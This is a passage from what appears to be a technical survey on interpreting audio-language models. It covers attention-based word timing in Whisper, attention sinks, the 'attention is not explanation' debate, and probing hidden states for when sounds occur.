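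The order of the steps matters too. Suppose the useful head gives only 5% of its total attention to audio, while each of the others gives 20%. Adding up the raw weights of the 32 heads before rescaling then gives the slam 1.6%, compared with 2.9% when each head is rescaled first.

### Word timings from Whisper's attention

This problem has been measured best in speech recognition, because researchers there have long used attention to find when each word was spoken. Whisper's decoder, which writes the transcript, receives the sound through separate cross-attention layers. In these layers, a text token can attend only to the encoder's output, so its weights already add up to one over the audio. According to *CrisperWhisper* (2024), each encoder vector covers 25 milliseconds of sound and starts 20 milliseconds after the previous one.

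Whisper originally gave times only for whole segments of speech. When the user EranML asked for the time of each word in *Time-codes from whisper*, the first reply recommended a separate program, WhisperX. A later reply pointed out that the March 2023 version of Whisper could also time each word.

The usual method places the attention weights in a grid with one row per text token and one column per step of audio. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then finds the path through the grid that collects the most attention while moving only forward in time. Suppose the transcript is "dog barks" and the audio has four steps:

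| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "barks" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Switching from "dog" to "barks" after step 2 gives a total of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.5. Switching one step earlier gives 1.4, and one step later gives 1.2. The algorithm therefore places the boundary after step 2, at 40 milliseconds.

Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, tested which of the 384 decoder heads in Whisper's medium model give good timings. For each recording, they ranked the heads by how concentrated their attention was, without using the true times, and averaged different numbers of the top-ranked heads. They also fed the model's own transcript back to it letter by letter, which improved the timings. The F1 scores below combine the share of predicted word endings that are right with the share of true endings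 found. A predicted ending is right if it is for the right word and within 50 milliseconds of the true time.

| Heads averaged | TIMIT (read sentences) | AMI (meetings) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 35.2 | 43.5 |
| Top 5 | 78.2 | 62.8 |
| Top 10 | 80.7 | 61.9 |
| Top 20 | 75.0 | 58.6 |
| All 384 | 42.4 | 28.0 |
| Best single head, chosen with the true times | 90.7 | 75.2 |

Averaging all heads gives roughly half the score of the top ten. Relying on only the most concentrated head is also risky, because a head can attend sharply to the wrong place. In the first row, this head was never the best one, and on TIMIT it did worse than the average of all 384.

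The scores in the bottom row are somewhat inflated, because the best of 384 heads was chosen separately for each recording, and a head can score well by chance. Chance can't explain most of the result, however, because the same 20 heads supplied the best result for 95% of the TIMIT sentences. Yeh and colleagues still found no small fixed set that worked consistently. The fixed set that Whisper now uses by default scored 41.2 on TIMIT, compared with 64.0 for its older method of averaging the upper half of the layers.

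These timings are much more precise than anything in the previous section, but the task is also easier. The program starts with the words in order, and the algorithm uses that order to rule out stray peaks. A question about a door slam gives only one event to look for, so there is no order to use. Even for words, training a model to write the times can work better than reading them from attention. *Word Level Timestamp Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition and Translation* (2025) describes a model trained this way. Its word times were more accurate than those read from the attention of a somewhat larger Whisper model at every tolerance from 240 to 480 milliseconds.

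Audio-language models that process audio and text in a single sequence have no separate cross-attention, but the same idea works if one keeps only the attention columns for the audio tokens. *DOA* (Papi and Bentivogli, 2026) does this for live translation. For each generated word, it finds the audio token that receives the most attention. If that token is too close to the end of the audio received so far, the system holds the word back and waits for more audio.

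In Papi and Bentivogli's tests on Microsoft's Phi4-Multimodal, averaging over all layers and heads was the best simple choice. No single layer improved both speed and quality, and six layers failed completely. Some heads did slightly better than the average. This is a counterexample to the Whisper result, though perhaps a limited one. Papi and Bentivogli identify heads by number alone, so each reported head seems to combine the heads with that number from every layer, which could hide a single good head. Their system also needs only a rough location, enough to tell whether a word depends on the newest sound.

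### How much attention the audio receives

Rescaling over the audio tokens removes information about how much attention the audio received in total. A head that spreads 40% of its attention evenly over the audio has a high audio share and a flat curve, while a head that puts only 3% on the audio, all of it on the slam, has a low share and a sharp peak. Many studies measure only the share, so they can't show which part of a recording a model attends to.

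Audio usually receives a small share of the attention. In *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked models which of several sounds started first, ended last or lasted longest, and measured the attention from the last prompt token, averaged over all heads. In Audio Flamingo 3, text received more attention than audio in most layers. The researchers saw similar patterns in their other models, but the result for Qwen2-Audio is doubtful. On each of the three tasks, its accuracy was the same to two decimal places with the real recording as with silence, and adding the recording to a written caption didn't change its accuracy either. The model may have ignored the sound completely, or a fault in the set-up may have kept the sound from reaching it.

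A low share of attention to the audio doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes little use of it. *Listen First, Then Answer* (Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system tokens, which open the prompt, received over 15 times as much attention per token as the audio, even when the answer could only come from the sound. Language models often give their opening tokens a lot of attention regardless of content, an effect called an attention sink. Researchers also dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all. When Kulkarni and colleagues altered the attention of two models, redistributing attention within the audio corrected more errors than increasing total attention to the audio.

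Glazer and colleagues looked for heads whose audio share says something about the answer. They gave Qwen2-Audio a set of multiple-choice questions and recorded the audio share of each of its 1,024 heads at the last prompt token. They then calculated the correlation between that share and whether the model answered correctly, and kept the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative. The weighted sum of these heads' audio shares is what they call a "listening" signal:

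signal = Σₕ *r*ₕ × shareₕ / Σₕ |*r*ₕ|

Here *r*ₕ is the head's correlation with correctness, so a head that attends to audio more when the model is wrong lowers the signal.

On questions not used to choose the heads, the signal predicted correct answers better than the same calculation with random heads. It was also higher when replacing the recording with silence changed the model's choice (p < 0.001). The second result is more useful because it connects attention to a change in the answer. But Glazer and colleagues don't report how large the difference was, so it isn't clear how well the signal would work for a single question.

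They also used the heads to increase the audio's influence on the model's answers. They ran each question twice, once with the recording and once with silence, and took the difference between the hidden states at the last prompt token. They averaged these differences over the nine layers that contained the 20 heads, giving more weight to layers with more of the heads, and added a multiple of the result to the model's final hidden state. This technique, called steering, raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on MMAU, a general test of audio understanding, from 49.20% to 57.25%. The test has 1,000 questions, so 57.25% is presumably an average over several runs. R1-AQA, a related model, improved from 64.50% to 69.40%.

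Glazer and colleagues used random heads as a control for two versions of the method. In the first, they steered with the layers containing the chosen heads, and Qwen2-Audio gained 2.2 points with 20 random heads, compared with 8.0 with the selected heads. In the second, they added only the chosen heads' own outputs. The 20 selected heads brought accuracy to 54.30%, while random heads left it at 49.42%.

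The first version uses the heads only to decide how much weight each layer gets, so any other 20 heads with the same distribution over layers would produce exactly the same steering. Its control compares the selected heads, which all lie in layers 14 to 26, with random heads from anywhere in the network, so it shows only that some layers are better to steer with than others. Only the second version tests the heads themselves, and its gain was 5.1 points. Neither version uses any information about time, so the results show that the model can make more use of a recording, but not which seconds it uses.

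### Attention while a model writes a time

Jeong and colleagues measured the audio share as a model writes a timestamp. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 on about 268,000 speech examples, each asking when a given phrase was spoken. The correct times came from whisper-timestamped, a program that applies the time-warping method to Whisper's cross-attention, so the models were learning to give times derived from another model's attention.

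Training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's mean IoU from 0.23 to 0.72, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.74, and Audio Flamingo 3's from 0.28 to 0.54. In one example, a phrase lasted from 12.05 to 14.29 seconds. The model placed it at 18.96 to 21.6 seconds before training and at 12.02 to 14.34 seconds after. In both models, attention from the timestamp tokens to the audio also increased in many layers after training.

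The researchers conclude that "grounding is listening", meaning that the model gives better times because it relies more on the sound. The measurements support only part of this. They cover total attention to audio, so they can't distinguish extra attention to second 13, where the phrase was, from extra attention to second 20.

Training without timestamps also raised the audio share. The researchers measured the share while versions of Qwen2.5-Omni reasoned about and answered general questions on speech. It was 7.5% in the original model, 9.4% after the timestamp training, and 9.8% after training on written reasoning without timestamps. The full method, which rewarded correct answers and reasoning that cited times, reached 10.3%.

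According to the paper's appendix, the researchers froze the language model during the timestamp training and trained only the component that passes audio to it. The training therefore changed the audio vectors but not the language model's weights, although Jeong and colleagues write that it seems to reshape the layers that take in outside evidence. It must have made the audio vectors attract more attention, and it may also have made their timing easier for the language model to use.

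### Where attention falls in each layer

In a case study, Yao and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio one 30-second clip of a TED talk and plotted the model's attention over time in six of its 32 layers. In layers 0 and 5, most of the attention fell at the edges of the clip, whatever the speaker was saying there. In layers 25 and 30, this pattern had mostly disappeared, and attention peaked sharply in the middle of the clip. The peaks matched the times Whisper gave for phrases such as "thesaurus handy" and "finished editing".

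The description of the early layers contradicts itself. The main text places the strongest attention at the "very end" of the sequence but gives the time as about 0 seconds, then mentions a weaker echo "at the end". The caption places the strongest attention at the start and calls this "attention front-loading". The start is more likely, since it fits the stated time and the weaker echo at the end.

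The late peaks suggest that the model can locate phrases whose times it states wrongly, but one clip is weak evidence. Yao and colleagues don't report which token's attention they plotted, how they combined the heads, or how closely the peaks match the phrases. A speaker says many phrases in 30 seconds, so a few peaks could fall on notable ones by chance. The result would be more convincing if they compared the attention on each phrase with what it would get if attention were spread evenly over the clip, or asked about a different phrase to see whether the peak moves.

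Yao and colleagues propose that the late layers locate the phrase correctly, but the early layers' bias toward the edges shifts the stated time away from it. They suggest that this also explains why timing errors were largest near the ends of a clip.

That explanation fits their data poorly. The consistent U-shaped errors came from Voxtral, while the attention plots came from Qwen2-Audio, whose errors followed no steady pattern. A pull towards the edges should make times more accurate for events near an edge and less accurate for those in the middle, which is the reverse of a U-shape. The researchers didn't test the explanation by intervening, for example by blocking the early layers' attention to the edges and checking whether the stated times improve.

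## Why attention to a moment does not show that it was used

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector a head adds to its output. It doesn't show what that vector contains or how the rest of the network uses it. An attention curve can therefore peak at second 20 when the answer doesn't depend on that moment, or be flat there when it does.

### Weights and value vectors

A head's output is a sum in which each token contributes its weight times its value vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a quiet stretch of our clip, 0.1 to the barking and the remaining 0.1 to text. For simplicity, treat each stretch as one token. If the value vector has length 0.1 for the quiet stretch and 5 for the barking, the contributions are:

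quiet stretch: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

barking: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The attention curve peaks during the quiet stretch, but the barking contributes about six times as much to the head's output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports this pattern in real models, where tokens with low attention weights can have very long value vectors.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose measuring the whole contribution instead of the weight alone. This is norm-weighted attention:

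contribution(*i*, *j*) = ‖weight(*i*, *j*) × *f*(*x*ⱼ)‖

Here *x*ⱼ is the hidden state of token *j*, and the double bars stand for length. The function *f* computes the value vector and then applies the head's output matrix, which can stretch or shrink that vector before it reaches the hidden state.

In BERT, a text model with 144 heads, the length of *f*(*x*) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 within a single head. The marker that separates passages often received a large weight, but in those heads its vectors were short, so it contributed little. Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a translation model to match German words with English ones. In the best layer, using contributions instead of weights reduced the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. Changing the step at which they read attention made a bigger difference. With weights alone, the error rate fell from 47.7% at the step that produces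 a word to 29.8% at the step that takes it as input.

This only partly fixes the problem, because a vector's length doesn't show its direction. If the barking adds (0.5, 0) to the output and a passing car adds (−0.5, 0), each contribution has length 0.5, but their sum is zero. A long vector may also carry information unrelated to the question.

### Tokens that attract attention for other reasons

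Attention sinks are an extreme case of the mismatch between attention weight and content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives far more attention than its information warrants. In one image model studied in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026), the first token of the prompt received about 30% of all attention.

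Rescaling attention over the audio tokens removes a sink at the start of the prompt, but a sink inside the recording would remain and look like an event. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on speech and lip movements created new sinks in the middle of the sequence. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) found sinks among the video tokens of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. At layer 31, the last token's attention to video rose sharply, mostly because of a few tokens at the beginnings of frames. When the researchers blocked all text tokens from attending to video or audio from that layer onward, accuracy went from 42.24% to 42.52%, so the peaks in those layers had no measurable effect on the answers. The experiment doesn't show how common such sinks are in audio.

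Woo and colleagues subtract the attention a model gives to silence, which removes the attention a position attracts in any recording. The importance of this step varies by model. On one dataset, skipping it lowered the mean IoU of their timing method by 0.121 for Qwen2-Audio, but changed it by less than 0.01 for Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3.

The subtraction can't remove attention that a sound attracts regardless of the question. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu (2026) used the same small version of Qwen2.5-Omni and asked different questions about the same spoken passage. For each question, they identified the quarter of audio tokens that received the most attention from the end of the prompt. These sets shared about 83% of their tokens, compared with 25% for random sets. The highest parts of a curve may therefore be much the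 same for "When does the door slam?" and "When does the dog bark?". Comparing two questions about one recording, as Shin did, shows which part of the curve depends on the question.

### Sound mixed across time

Reading a token's position as a time assumes that the token contains the sound from that time. This is only roughly true even before the encoder's attention layers. According to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), each Whisper vector combines about five spectrogram columns. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the previous one, so the vector spans about 65 milliseconds. *CrisperWhisper* gives 25 milliseconds for each vector, but that is the length of one column. After pooling, each Qwen2-Audio token spans about 85 milliseconds, although the tokens are only 40 milliseconds apart.

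The attention layers of a 30-second encoder mix in earlier and later sounds from much further away, so the vector for second 12 may carry information from second 3 or second 20. *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models* (2025) plotted this attention for a 10-second clip in the last encoder layer of Audio Flamingo 3. A few positions received most of the attention from all the others. It suggests that these positions hold the most relevant sound, in which case the encoder has copied information about a few moments across the whole clip. But they could also be attention sinks, which pass on very little information.

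An attention peak at second 12 may therefore mean that the language model is collecting information about a sound at second 3. The language model's layers can mix the audio further, since each audio token can attend to earlier ones. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked attention between different chunks of audio inside the language model, answers hardly changed. They suggest that the encoder had already mixed the sound within each chunk. Mixing within chunks doesn't explain why the model didn't need to exchange information between them, especially as Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder processes audio in separate 2-second blocks. The questions may not have required comparing distant sounds.

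### Information that text tokens have already collected

The last token of the prompt doesn't need to attend to the slam if an earlier text token has already done so. *Direct or Mediated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models, including Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo Next, by blocking one attention route at a time in five neighbouring layers. For transcription, accuracy generally fell most when the answer tokens couldn't attend to the audio. For questions about sounds, it generally fell more when the prompt tokens couldn't attend to the audio, or when the answer tokens couldn't attend to the prompt.

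Suharitdamrong and colleagues found the same indirect route in models that watch video. When they deleted all audio tokens after layer 26, accuracy on questions about what someone said stayed at 50.25%, but accuracy on questions about changes in the sound fell from 42.22% to 40.00%. An attention curve read from the last token in layer 30 could therefore be flat during the slam even if the answer depends on the slam. Reading the curve from the name of the event instead may catch the transfer of information from the sound. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that, for some questions, this information affects the answer through the token that names the queried property.

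The same problem affects experiments that block attention. Gupta and colleagues use the term "lazy blocking" for stopping only the token that produces the answer from attending to the blocked part, because other tokens can still pass the information on. Their alternative, "total blocking", stops every later token from attending to it.

### Later layers can ignore what a head collects

An attention head adds its output to the hidden state, but later layers may not use that output or may cancel it. If one head raises the logit of "door" by 2 and a later layer lowers it by 2, the head's attention has no net effect on that logit.

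Strong attention to the audio doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) measured attention while Audio Flamingo 3 described recordings. In layers 15 to 22, the audio received about as much attention when the model named sounds that weren't there as when it named real ones. The attention could fall at different positions in the two cases, so its location may be more informative than its amount. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found something similar in a text model told not to use a particular word. The forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't.

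In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, information reached the text tokens but often didn't lead to a correct answer. Audio Flamingo Next answered only 35% of questions about two joined music clips correctly, while a probe on its prompt tokens identified the clips' genres with 90% accuracy. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the questions also asked about order and location, but a lack of genre information in the hidden states can't explain the low score.

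### An interval, an audio token and a hidden state

Studies often treat three things as the same "moment". For the door slam, they are:

| Object | In the example | Methods that examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Interval of the waveform | the sound from 20.0 to 20.4 seconds | asking for times, silencing or moving the sound |
| Audio token | the vectors at positions 500 to 509 when they enter the language model | deleting or replacing tokens |
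| Hidden states computed from it | the vectors at those positions, and at later text tokens, after each layer | attention curves, probes, blocking attention, copying hidden states |

Silencing the slam in the recording also removes its traces from other tokens. Those traces remain if only the slam's ten tokens are deleted. Blocking attention to those ten positions from layer 20 onward leaves the traces too, along with whatever the text tokens collected from the ten positions in earlier layers. The three experiments can therefore each give a different result for the same clip without any of them being wrong.

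An attention curve shows which hidden states a head collects information from in a given layer. It shows which seconds of the recording that information comes from only if each hidden state still mainly represents its own slice of the audio.

### The dispute in language research

Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions well before audio-language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text in both directions and then used one attention layer to combine the hidden states into a prediction. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high weights should matter most, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

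The first experiment removed one word at a time and compared the resulting change in the prediction with that word's attention weight. The average rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. The prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classification by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but both gave the same prediction. In some cases changing the weights did change the prediction, such as when a patient's record contained clear evidence of diabetes.

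Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, so replacing them by hand creates a combination the model might never produce. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average film review in their data had 179 words, so there are many ways to combine the weights into one score.

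One test of whether attention explains a model's output is to train the network with equal weights for all words. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention explained little there because the model did almost as well without it. Another test is to give the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The original network's weights evidently contained useful information about which words mattered.

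Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, which was harder than changing the weights separately for each text. On film reviews, one such model kept an F1 score of 0.905 with an attention distance of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. However, the simpler network scored only 0.700 with that model's weights. They conclude that attention can offer a plausible explanation of how a model reached its prediction, but that researchers should be cautious about treating it as the only faithful one.

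Later work limits what either side can claim. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a large distance between two sets of weights doesn't show whether the second is an artificial trick or another reasonable explanation. For example, a film review may contain several damning words, and attention to any of them could reasonably explain a negative rating. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with alternative attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method didn't produce different attention on those tasks.

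### How far the dispute applies to audio

Jain and Wallace suggest that their correlations were weak because their encoder mixed information between words before the attention layer combined them, so a weight on one word could reflect information from another. With a simpler encoder that didn't mix words, attention agreed much better with the effect of removing words. The same explanation applies to audio, because Whisper's encoder mixes information from different moments in a similar way.

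Their shuffling test is harder to apply to Qwen2-Audio. In their networks, information could reach the prediction only through one attention layer. Qwen2-Audio has 1,024 heads, so shuffling the weights of one head may leave the prediction unchanged because other heads carry the same information. Shuffling the weights of all the heads doesn't keep the hidden states fixed, because changing an early layer changes the input to later layers.

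Their measure of distance also suits words better than sound. If a head moves all its attention from token 504 to token 505, the distance reaches its maximum of 0.69, even though both tokens are part of the same door slam. For audio, an alternative set of weights should count as different only if it shifts attention to a different event.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-made weights still holds, and it is a reason to change the sound or the question and let the model compute its own attention. Their test with equal weights is easy to adapt by spreading a head's audio attention evenly over the clip while keeping its total the same. If the answers don't get worse, they didn't depend on where that head's attention peaked. Training a complete alternative model would take far more compute for a network with billions of parameters.

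### What would count as evidence of use

A sound is necessary for an answer if removing it weakens the answer. It is sufficient if the answer survives when that sound is all that remains. For a stretch of sound *S*, the logit margin gives a measure of each:

necessity(*S*) = margin(full recording) − margin(recording without *S*)

sufficiency(*S*) = margin(only *S*) − margin(silence baseline)

In the earlier example, silencing the slam lowered the margin of "door" from 4.0 to 0.5, so the slam's necessity is 3.5. If the margin is 3.6 with only the slam and 0.4 with silence, the slam's sufficiency is 3.2. Together, these scores are strong evidence that the model uses the slam.

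Testing only whether a sound is necessary, or only whether it is sufficient, can miss a sound that the model uses. If a recording contains two slams, the margin could stay high when either one is removed, so neither would seem necessary. The question "How many seconds passed between the bark and the slam?" requires both sounds, so neither is sufficient on its own.

Both tests also need a control that removes an equal amount of the recording, because removing any part can disrupt a model. Park and colleagues trained a simple predictor of how much attention each audio token would receive, then deleted the 10% of tokens with the highest predictions from Voxtral's input. This raised the word error rate by 53 percentage points more than deleting the same number of equally loud tokens. Deleting control tokens with a similar spread of positions also raised the error rate far less. Attention can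 therefore help identify tokens that matter, at least for transcription, but the evidence for this comes from the deletions.

Deleting an equal number of randomly chosen model parts may not be an adequate control. In all five models that Woo and colleagues tested, blocking the heads that follow an event weakened the preference for the correct interval more than blocking matched random heads did. When they instead chose random heads so that blocking them removed an equal amount of attention, the difference was no longer statistically significant for Qwen2.5-Omni, or in one of two comparisons for Audio Flamingo 3. So part of the original difference may have come from how much attention the researchers removed rather than which heads they blocked.

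## Training a probe to read timing from hidden states

Attention weights don't show what the hidden states contain, so researchers test for timing information by training a probe on those states. The method comes from language research, and Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes its use there to look for linguistic properties.

### Building a timing probe

Suppose we want to know whether layer 12 of a model contains the timing of barking. We run many labelled recordings through the model and save the hidden state of every audio token after that layer. Each token gets the label 1 if a dog is barking during its slice of sound and 0 if not. In our 30-second clip, tokens 250 to 374 get a 1 and the other 625 get a 0. The simplest probe then computes a probability for each token:

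*p*(*i*) = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the token's hidden state, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, while the audio-language model stays frozen. We test the probe on recordings it wasn't trained on. Testing it on individual held-out tokens from the training recordings would be too easy, because neighbouring tokens contain overlapping sound.

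Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a probe detects short sounds, because a probe that never predicts the door slam is still right on 740 of the clip's 750 tokens. Researchers therefore often use the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random token from inside the event above a random token from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

If the audio comes before the question, the audio's hidden states don't depend on the question, so a single probe marks the same times whether the question is about a dog or a door. A researcher can train a separate probe for each kind of sound, put the question before the audio, or read the hidden state at the event's name instead.

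### What a good score does and doesn't show

A good score shows that a probe can extract the timing, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained text models on tasks that did or didn't require a property such as a verb's tense. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. Audio tokens are especially likely to contain timing information that the model doesn't use, because they have to represent the sound before the model has processed the question.

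The probe may also have learned the task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task in which every word had a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can solve this only by memorizing words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

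| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the large one does almost as well on nonsense labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

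A small probe is easier to interpret but can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, so *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high score on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own method reached 74.48% on these labels, which would make it the least selective method, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The hidden states may have contributed to the score, for instance by making each word easy to identify.

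If most slams in the training set happen around second 20, a timing probe can score well just by recognizing that a token is near position 500. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for text models that would also work here. One gives every position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by reading the position from the hidden state. The other shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. In our example, this would swap the labels of token 500 between recordings, so the probe could learn how often slams occur at second 20 but not which recordings have one there.

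### Timing at the name of the event

Primus and Widmer built several such controls into their probe. They mixed two sounds into 30-second backgrounds, asked the model "Is there [sound]?", and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict the sound's midpoint from the hidden state at the last token of its name. They trained the probe on 40 kinds of sound and tested it on 10 others, so it couldn't succeed by learning a separate rule for each sound.

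At the best layers, the probe's average error was 3.5 to 4 seconds. If the midpoints were spread evenly over the recording, always guessing 15 seconds would give an average error of 7.5 seconds. The error was larger when the probe predicted the other sound's time from the same token, or the named sound's time from the first word of the prompt. The hidden state at the name therefore contains rough timing for that sound in particular.

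The model also seems to store timing as a fraction of the recording's length. In real recordings of varying length, relative position explained 43% to 53% of the variation in the hidden states along the two main directions associated with time, while position in seconds explained 19% to 31%. A model that stores a slam as "two thirds of the way through" still needs the recording's length to answer "20 seconds".

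A model may contain more precise timing information than a probe recovers. When Primus and Widmer asked for start times in real recordings, MOSS-Audio was off by 2.01 seconds on average and Qwen3-Omni by 2.21, both smaller errors than the probe's. Their recordings were different from the probe's and often shorter, but these models probably have more precise timing information somewhere other than at the event's name.

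### Reading the time from the audio tokens

An, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Decode Never*, used the same idea to locate sounds faster. They put the question before the audio so the audio tokens' hidden states can depend on it. A small prediction head scores each audio token from its hidden state after the last layer, using one weight vector for all questions. A short program picks the token with the highest score and converts its position into seconds, so the model doesn't have to write a number.

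They tried two ways of training this head. The binary version judges each token separately, like the probe above. The other treats events as a Poisson process, a standard model of events that occur at a varying rate. For a single event, this amounts to a softmax over the whole recording:

*p*(*k*) = exp(*w* · *h*ₖ) / Σₘ exp(*w* · *h*ₘ)

Here *p*(*k*) is the probability that the event starts at audio token *k*. Raising the score of one token lowers the probability of all the others, so the head can't assign a high probability to every token at once.

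Unlike an ordinary probe, the main version also trains the whole audio-language model. An and colleagues compared it with the same model trained to write timestamps as text. The tasks were to find when a word starts in read speech, when a given speaker starts among up to ten, and when a human sound such as singing starts. These are the percentages of correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni:

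| Method | Words, within 40 ms | Speakers, within 100 ms | Human sounds, within 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model writes the time | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Original model frozen, binary head trained | 6 | 19 | 19 |
| Trained model writes the time | 97.1 | 75.3 | 56.9 |
| Trained model, binary head | 96.5 | 75.5 | 55.8 |
| Trained model, Poisson head | 98.1 | 76.5 | 58.5 |

The Poisson head is slightly more accurate than written timestamps and much faster. Writing a start and end time takes 7 to 10 text tokens, which the model must generate one at a time, while the head scores all audio tokens at once. The head was over 50 times faster with a few recordings at a time and at least about 3 times faster with large batches. However, it must be given the number of events to find. Training it on word times also lowered the model's score on MMAU, the general audio test, from 63.3% to 60.7%.

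The two methods differed most at times outside the training range. After training on words from the first 4 seconds, the model that writes timestamps as text correctly placed only 1.5% of words between seconds 4 and 8, compared with 97.3% for the Poisson head. After training on the first 16 seconds, the figures for the next 4 seconds were 0% and 98.1%. The text model failed because the new times required numbers it had never practised writing. *GigaChat Audio* reports a similar problem on a larger scale, where training only on short recordings didn't carry over to long ones.

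### Information that was there and information that training added

Shin objects that when a trained head succeeds, we can't tell whether the information was already in the model or the head learned it. The objection is even stronger for An and colleagues' main results, because they changed the whole model. Their 98.1% result shows what Qwen2.5-Omni can learn to do, but we can't infer from it what the hidden states contained before training.

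With the model frozen (second row of the table), the head found 19% of speakers and human sounds, several times as many as the original model's written answers did. Some of these could have been found from position alone, since clips cut from longer recordings often begin with a sound already under way. For words, the head's average error was 2.21 seconds, no better than the 2.17 seconds for the written times. So a linear head could read only a little timing from the original model's last layer.

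The final layer is a poor place to look for timing, because a model normally discards its final hidden states at the audio tokens. A single weight vector also works only if the model marks the requested moment in the same way for every question, and its original training didn't require this. The low score therefore doesn't rule out more accurate timing information in earlier layers or in a form that a single weight vector can't read.

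Freezing the model ensures that the probe's results don't come from changes to the model's weights, and training the probe on random labels shows how much it can memorize. But a probe might find a door slam just as well from the spectrogram, so neither control shows what the language model contributes. Training the same probe on the encoder's output, or on a model with random weights, would help test this. Another option is to avoid training, as Shin does by using the margin between "yes" and "no" and Woo and colleagues do by using attention heads.

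### Reading hidden states through the model's vocabulary

The logit lens also avoids training. It takes the output matrix *W*, which normally computes the logits from the final hidden state, and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

*p* = softmax(*W* *h*)

If "dog" is the most probable animal at layer 20, that layer already favours the answer, at least in a form that the output matrix can decode.

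In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied this to Qwen2-Audio and two other models. They used 500 recordings for each of four properties: the speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the kind of animal. They applied the lens to the last token of a prompt ending with words such as "The speaker's gender is". For each layer, they counted how often the correct label was more probable than the other possible labels.

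When the model's final answer was right, this score generally rose with depth. When the answer was wrong, the score often peaked in an earlier layer and then fell. The fall is expected, because the recordings were sorted by final answer, so the score must end at 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. The earlier peak is more informative because it means some layers favoured the correct label before later ones replaced it. In one test, Yang and colleagues took the hidden state from such a layer and added it to the hidden state five layers later. This raised DeSTA2's accuracy on animals by 16.3% of its original value, though they appear to have chosen the strength of the addition using the test recordings.

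Yang and colleagues also calculated the average layer at which each property becomes readable. In Qwen2-Audio, which has 32 layers, this was 24.4 for gender and 29.9 for emotion, with accuracies of 86% and 64%. They conclude that earlier recognition generally goes with higher accuracy, possibly because more layers remain to refine the answer. But the correlation was significant in only one of the three models until they left out gender. Without gender, each correlation is based on three properties and three wordings of the prompt.

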